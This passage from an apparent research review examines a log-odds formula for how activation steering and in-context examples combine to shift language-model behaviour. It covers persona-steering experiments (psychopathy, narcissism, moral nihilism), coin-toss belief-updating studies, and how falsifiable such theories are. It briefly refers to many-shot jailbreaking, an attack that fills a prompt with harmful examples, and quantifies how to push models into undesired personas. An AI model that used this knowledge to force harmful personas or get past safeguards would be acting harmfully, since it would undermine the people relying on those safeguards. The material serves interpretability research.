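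1. Examples in the prompt are evidence, but each new one adds less than the one before. N examples contribute γN^s, where s is less than 1.
2. The model represents the concept as a direction in its internal state and reads it off with a weighted sum. Each unit of steering then adds the same amount, a, whatever the prompt.

This gives

log-odds of the concept = b + am + γN^s,

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The probability of behaviour that matches the concept is σ of this number. It therefore follows an S-shaped curve as either steering or evidence increases.

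Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. The table gives the probability of the behaviour.

| Steering, m | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

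N = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/s).

Here that means 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 4 with m = 2. With 16 examples in the prompt, raising m from 0 to 2 takes the behaviour from 12% to 88%, so a modest change in steering can produce a sudden shift.

### How well the formula predicted behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that Llama-3.1-8B does not normally adopt, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, then asked it yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. For each persona, they fitted the formula's four constants to the results at some steering strengths and used the fitted formula to predict the results at others.

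The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona takes over. The formula did about as well with Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though the correlation for Qwen's takeover points was 0.91. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with reversed sentiment labels, but only 0.87 for personas that the model already favoured.

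The S-shaped curve in the number of examples was already known from many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of harmful behaviour. The claim that steering and examples add in log-odds was new. In the table, moving from 4 to 36 examples raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.50, and one unit of steering raises it from 0.02 to 0.12. Doing both would give 0.60 if the effects added as probabilities, but the formula, which adds them in log-odds, gives 0.88. Results near 0.60, or a steering effect in log-odds that changed with the number of examples, would have refuted the claim.

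The additivity and the takeover points therefore count as a *prediction supported*, with two reservations. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and any smooth S-shaped surface is fairly easy to interpolate. A stricter test would check whether adding an interaction term between steering and examples improves the held-out predictions. The results also don't establish that belief is the explanation. Ordinary logistic regression with the same two inputs has the same formula, so any mechanism that adds both effects to one internal score would fit equally well.

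### Later challenges

If steering changes a model's belief, that belief should respond to new evidence the way a belief formed from examples does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed models a record of tosses and added a steering vector at the last few positions of the record, so that each model predicted heads as often as it would after a different record. Then they showed the models 16 new tosses.

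In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the steering effect survived the new tosses, compared with 42% of the effect of real tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place, so the new evidence must have removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, steering at 16 positions lasted at least as well as real evidence, with 40% of the effect surviving compared with 29%.

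This limits the theory but does not refute its formula. Bigelow and colleagues steer continuously, including while the model reads the examples, and Li and colleagues agree that continuous steering adds a constant to the log-odds. The formula does not cover a single intervention, which in the two smaller models changed the answer without producing a belief that held up.

Li and colleagues also found a problem with treating prompts as evidence. For a perfect Bayesian, a list of 64 tosses and a statement of the totals are equally informative. They measured how many new tosses each form was worth in nine models, based on how far new tosses moved the model's estimate. The list was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the totals 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, both forms were worth 58 to 67. A theory that counts examples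 but ignores their form will therefore leave out part of a prompt's effect.

The formula also assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, so that steering towards one doesn't affect the others. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a counterexample in which steering towards sadness also changed the model's belief in anger.

### What could absorb a failed prediction

The belief model makes precise predictions because its formula has few constants, which researchers can fit under one set of conditions and test under another. Sharpening predicts only that the base model will catch up at some large enough k. If the base model still trails at k = 256, a defender of sharpening can ask for k = 1,024, say that a success rate of one in a million means the ability was already there, or say that RL sharpened the steps instead of the answers. If the base model wins, a critic can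 reply that it was guessing or that the RL run was too long.

The belief model also allows such adjustments. At high steering strengths, behaviour drifts towards 50–50 whatever the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues restrict the formula to the range of strengths where behaviour changes steadily. They found this range, which differs between personas, by looking at the results. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They suggest that the model may represent belief non-linearly, that the vectors may have been poor, or that the model may lack the concept. Any of these explanations would leave the theory intact, but researchers can check some of them separately, for instance by testing whether a probe can find the concept in the model's activations.

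*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) adapts the example part of the formula to a task where models learn the structure of a graph from a prompt. It adds a starting accuracy and a maximum accuracy for each hypothesis, plus a penalty for complicated hypotheses. These additions make the formula more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than a good fit with the original four constants.

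Sharpening could become as testable if researchers fixed k, the benchmark and the standard for correct reasoning before training. They would also need to estimate the base model's pass rate on each problem using far more than k attempts, because a model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it once in a thousand attempts or only once in a billion.
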